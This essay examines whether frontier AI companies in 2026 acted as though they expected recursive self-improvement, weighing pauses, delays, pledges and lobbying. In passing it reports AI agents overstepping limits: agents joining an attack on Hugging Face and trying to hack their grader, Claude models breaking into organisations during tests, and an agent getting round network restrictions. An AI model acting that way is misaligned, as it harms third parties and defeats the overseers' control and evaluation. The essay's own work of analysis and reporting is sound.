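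The remark is useful evidence because he was speaking to employees, who could see for themselves how well the agents worked, and because he was describing nearly the same months in which Anthropic had reported its largest gains. But he had a difficult reorganisation to defend, and it would have been easier to blame slow technology than poor management. Agents may also have helped Anthropic's engineers more than Meta's, since Anthropic builds its agents partly around its own work. The remark shows that a company can invest heavily in AI agents without seeing the acceleration that Anthropic described, but Anthropic's account of its own gains could still be accurate.

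In August Zuckerberg published another essay on superintelligence, in which he imagined an assistant that helps him sleep, exercise and bake with his daughter. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts this assistant with the agents that other frontier developers were selling to automate work. Meta makes its money from people's free time, so a vision of home life suits its business better than one of automated laboratories.

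### Other reasons for the differences

The companies differ in many ways besides their need for capital, including their cultures. Anthropic's founders had bet their careers on scaling, while Hassabis thought further breakthroughs were needed. He might have been just as cautious at a company that was short of money.

Securities law is a weaker explanation. Fear of shareholder lawsuits might make Google more careful than a private company, but Meta was also publicly traded when Zuckerberg reported his "glimpses", so being publicly traded can't by itself explain why he and Hassabis differed.

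The quality of the companies' coding agents is probably the most important alternative explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the best agents, and their staff had watched them take over much of their programming. Meta's executives, by contrast, were counting on agents like Anthropic's. If the sincere-belief explanation is right, companies with stronger internal results should have made stronger claims, and in 2026 they broadly did. But the two companies with the best agents also depended most on outside capital, so comparing them with Google and Meta can't show whether agent quality or the need for capital mattered more.

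Start-ups help a little in separating the two explanations, because some of them need capital but have no successful coding agent. Richard Socher was reportedly raising hundreds of millions of dollars for his start-up in January 2026, when Axios quoted him as saying, "AI is code, and AI can code." He added that closing the loop correctly could automate the scientific method. His confidence fits the financing explanation, but he presumably believed self-improving AI would work before he sought funding, since he founded the company to build it.

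Google's language became bolder in September 2026, when Logan Kilpatrick reported "early signs" of RSI. A new need for capital doesn't easily explain the change, because Google could still pay for its research without selling shares to the public. Better models could explain it, and so could the wish not to look as if it was falling behind two rivals who had been using the phrase since June.

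## Whether the companies acted as believers would

Kilpatrick's remark about "early signs" of recursive self-improvement (RSI) cost Google nothing, but stopping a training run or keeping a finished model off the market can cost a company a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic both took such steps in 2026. These sacrifices are evidence of belief in RSI only if a company that didn't expect it would have been less likely to make them, so the events just before them matter.

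| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | The models were extremely good at finding software flaws |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked another company in July |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
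| September | OpenAI | Other training and tool use with its most capable models | An agent had got around network restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

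The table leaves out the June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the White House imposed it. Anthropic flew staff to Washington to try to get it lifted, thezvi reports.

### Pauses after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it thought it had isolated. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the agents tried to hack into the "grader" scoring them. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

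Most companies would probably have done something similar. A developer whose agents have just broken into another business needs to find out why before it trains more of them, whether or not it expects them to build their successors. It also has to consider lawsuits and investigations. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach, and the Federal Trade Commission was already looking into several AI companies. Anthropic's August pause came after it admitted that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

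OpenAI's wider pause in September also followed incidents involving agents. Press Trust of India traces it to an agent that bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters says OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, but a company that sells agents to businesses has good commercial reasons not to release one that exceeds its authority.

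The pauses suggest that OpenAI takes the danger from its agents seriously, since halting training slows research and delaying a release doesn't. But they are weak evidence that it expects RSI. If nine in ten companies that expected RSI would have paused after such an attack, and seven in ten of the others would have too, someone who started at even odds should raise the probability that OpenAI expects RSI to only about 56%.

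### A model that customers couldn't use but staff could

Anthropic made a larger commercial sacrifice in the spring. Amodei writes, in a post that thezvi reproduces, that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to selected partners for cyber defence. It didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. thezvi writes in *AI #163* that Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months by waiting.

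Anthropic benefited from holding Mythos back. The model became its most persuasive lobbying tool, and the company avoided the lawsuits and public anger that might have followed if criminals had used the model. It could also afford to wait, since its annual recurring revenue had risen from $9 billion at the start of the year to $30 billion by April.

Even if Anthropic acted purely out of caution, its concern was hacking. Its own staff were already using Mythos Preview in the spring. Keeping a model from rivals while using it to build the next one doesn't slow RSI, and could well widen the company's lead. In September Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested something similar for the whole industry. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the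 public. That would protect people from some misuse, but the companies would keep using AI to improve AI where nobody else could see it.

### A call to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had also changed his mind. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

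He also said that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people much, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

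The essay proposes three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he was right, a market leader with no fear of RSI might also have proposed it. The proposal did annoy the president. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", but also that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support.

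Admitting evaluators is more of a sacrifice, because a company normally controls what outsiders learn about it. Amodei acknowledged that even in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Someone working inside the company can find out whether it follows its stated safety practices. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Both companies gained a reputation for openness, and perhaps more influence over any law that makes such access compulsory. They also seem to have delivered less than they promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks they are doing good things but not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

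### Six weeks and fourteen days

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is better evidence of belief than the earlier pauses, because by his account no incident caused it. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei as aiming to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

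Anthropic also diverted technical staff to safety work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following, including senior team leaders. That is only about 2% of the company, but many came from the teams that make its models more capable. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that Anthropic limited internal use of one model while it continued testing. This bears more directly on RSI than a delayed release does, since a model can't help build its successor if researchers can't use it.

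*Same Song, New Ticker*, from a sceptical software developer's newsletter, Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the training begin. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. It had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, listing it among the risk factors as a wait of "more than a month" to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The newsletter complains that Anthropic described the delay as a risk before the listing and as safety leadership afterwards.

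The prospectus partly supports Anthropic, though. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, so the delay was probably real, as the newsletter grants, and a company that wanted only publicity would be unlikely to have first announced it in a long list of risks. The motive is harder to establish, because model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and it would want to protect them from theft even if it thought RSI was a fantasy. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

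Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build better ones addresses RSI more directly. In an essay, Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. But the rule exempts safety research, Anthropic decides what qualifies, and Tech Trenches found no promise that anyone would check. Amodei wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

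OpenAI made its own promise a few hours later. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, and said they would rather never build one than lose control of it. They didn't specify a limit, a date or an enforcer, so the promise hasn't required OpenAI to give anything up so far.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Some of Anthropic's other decisions are harder to reconcile with its warnings. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making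 important decisions, and that nothing in the new version is a commitment.

Anthropic seems to have abandoned its pledge once it became hard to keep, but this is poor evidence that the company didn't expect dangerous AI. If its leaders had thought such models were decades away, they could have kept the pledge without giving anything up and enjoyed the reputation it brought. They dropped it in the same month that they first had Mythos-class models, which suggests they thought they might soon have to act on it. Lawyers preparing for a share sale may also have wanted to get rid of an open-ended promise. Anthropic's leaders could have believed the danger was close and still been unwilling to stop alone.

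In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms, Fortune reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* gives the company's reason: the lead would otherwise pass to whoever kept going. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab". Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". That was a bit too cynical, since Anthropic later delayed a model by six weeks on its own, though this was far short of a pause.

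Ten days after calling for a slower pace, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Anthropic must have nearly finished the model when it made the call, so the release was less hypocritical than it looked. The company's prospectus better explains why it finds it hard to slow down. It describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to Wang and Soni of Reuters.

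Wang and Soni also note that Anthropic used 6% of its research computing for safety in one week of July. This seems low for a company whose chief executive says risk prevention can't keep up. But safety research may need less computing power than training experiments, and a figure from July can't show how Anthropic responded to an essay published in September. If the share were still near 6% in late 2027, it would be hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote.

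### Leading in order to influence

Amodei answers much of this criticism by arguing that a responsible company has more influence at the frontier. He calls his strategy a "race to the top" and gives an example in his November essay. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can put similar pressure on them.

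He admits that there is "a real tension" because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he thinks, improving them doesn't justify the race to superintelligence. It's also unclear how much influence Anthropic has had. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that other companies' similar safety policies don't prove that Anthropic inspired them, because the companies may all have been responding to regulators.

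The strategy may be right, but it makes Anthropic's sacrifices almost as hard to interpret as its racing. A company that accepts the argument for it will make only sacrifices that leave it near the front, and a company that makes sacrifices to improve its reputation will also keep them small.

The strategy's implications depend on whether Anthropic has to be first. After the White House accord in September, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place", which would mean it could never give up the lead. But in a footnote to the November essay, Amodei wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could delay for much longer than six weeks and keep some influence. Its reluctance to do so would then need another explanation, such as the commercial cost of falling behind or fear of whoever would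 take its place.

### The hidden safeguards

Anthropic's most ambiguous decision was to release Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden safeguards that limited its help with frontier AI development. According to the system card, which Willison quotes, the safeguards applied to requests about tasks such as building pretraining software, spreading training across many machines or designing AI chips.

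Fable's safeguards for hacking and biology were visible to the user. For AI development, Fable would instead keep answering but less well. Anthropic said it could do this by changing the user's prompt before the model processed it, fine-tuning a small part of the model to be less helpful on the subject, or using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

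Someone who expects RSI has a fairly simple argument for restricting Claude with hidden safeguards. If Claude can speed up the development of better models, selling it without restrictions gives every other developer the same help, including reckless ones. Hiding the safeguards makes them harder to get around, because people who see a refusal can keep rephrasing the request until it works. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The card argued that enforcing the ban with safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

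But those terms also protect Anthropic's business, so critics saw self-interest in them. Willison found the justification "pretty science-fiction" and disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. An academic whose training code ran badly could not have told whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had made it less helpful on purpose.

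Jeremy Howard proposed the opposite rule. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else could use it freely. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but he argued that a company that does should start with itself. He claimed that under his rule the frontier wouldn't advance "by definition", but it could. If the leader's model is at level 10 and a rival's is at level 9, the rival could use the leader's model to build one at level 11. The rival would then be the leader and would have to stop using its own best model for frontier research, so no company could keep using its best model to extend its lead.

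Fear of RSI would have led to different rules than commercial self-interest would. A company mainly afraid of RSI would have restricted its own researchers at least as much as its customers. Anthropic at first restricted only its customers, and took more than five months to adopt even a 14-day wait for itself. Its leaders may have thought the technology was safer with them than with others, but that belief is hard to distinguish from self-interest, even for the people who hold it. However, Anthropic disclosed the safeguards when users might never have noticed them, and a company that only wanted to sabotage competitors would have kept quiet.

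Anthropic withdrew the policy after the outcry from researchers. It had estimated that keeping the safeguards would put very little traffic at risk, though it might have lost the goodwill of potential recruits. If Anthropic thought the safeguards were important for slowing RSI, it gave them up rather easily.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. Amodei had publicly asked in June for stronger powers. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who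 runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. He also promised to revise the part on state laws.

The leak led Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, to ask what kind of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine things it had done in the past year. Some concerned growth, such as designing its own chips, signing deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spending heavily on computing to accelerate its AI research. Others concerned safety, including the weakened pause pledge and the draft bill. Calvin also mentioned a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

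Amodei replied that Anthropic's costly choices far outweighed Calvin's list. He cited the delay to Mythos, the company's support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and its clash with the Department of War in February. He said Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control and supports export controls that upset industry partners it depends on. He added that its filters against bioweapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own looser ones. He called the growth items ordinary business and defended the changes to the pause pledge as necessary for flexibility, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better.

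He also conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice. Export controls, for instance, hold back Chinese competitors. The biology filters are the hardest to explain this way, because they annoy paying customers and bring more mockery than praise, though they also protect Anthropic, since a bioweapon made with Claude's help could destroy the company. thezvi doesn't think any of the choices were nefarious schemes, but he believes other considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

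The bigger problem is that Amodei's examples are mostly about weapons, hacking, China and regulation. In thezvi's summary of them, none involves Anthropic slowing its own research. Calvin's list, by contrast, includes the money Anthropic spends on speeding up that research and the 26% of the work that Claude now leads. Until Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it had made its largest sacrifices over other dangers and few over recursive self-improvement, the danger it was advertising most.

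### What employees gave up

Employees have fewer interests to weigh than a company does. More than 1,000 people at frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 joint statement on pacing automated AI development. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) took the statement as a sign that Anthropic's main concern was spreading to other laboratories. The concern probably was spreading, but signing didn't take much courage, since several of the companies' leaders had signed too.

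Resigning can cost employees their shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest two months before its shares began trading and, according to NDTV, before his equity had vested. He probably would not have given up the shares if he thought RSI was just a marketing slogan. Vox reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose OpenAI shares, probably worth a large sum, to leave the company without promising not to criticise it.

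Very few people have done this, and others with similar fears have stayed. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. People like him may think they can do more good from inside, which is Amodei's argument applied to a single career. Coxon evidently took the danger at least as seriously as the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they did, and he left because he didn't think either company was acting on it.
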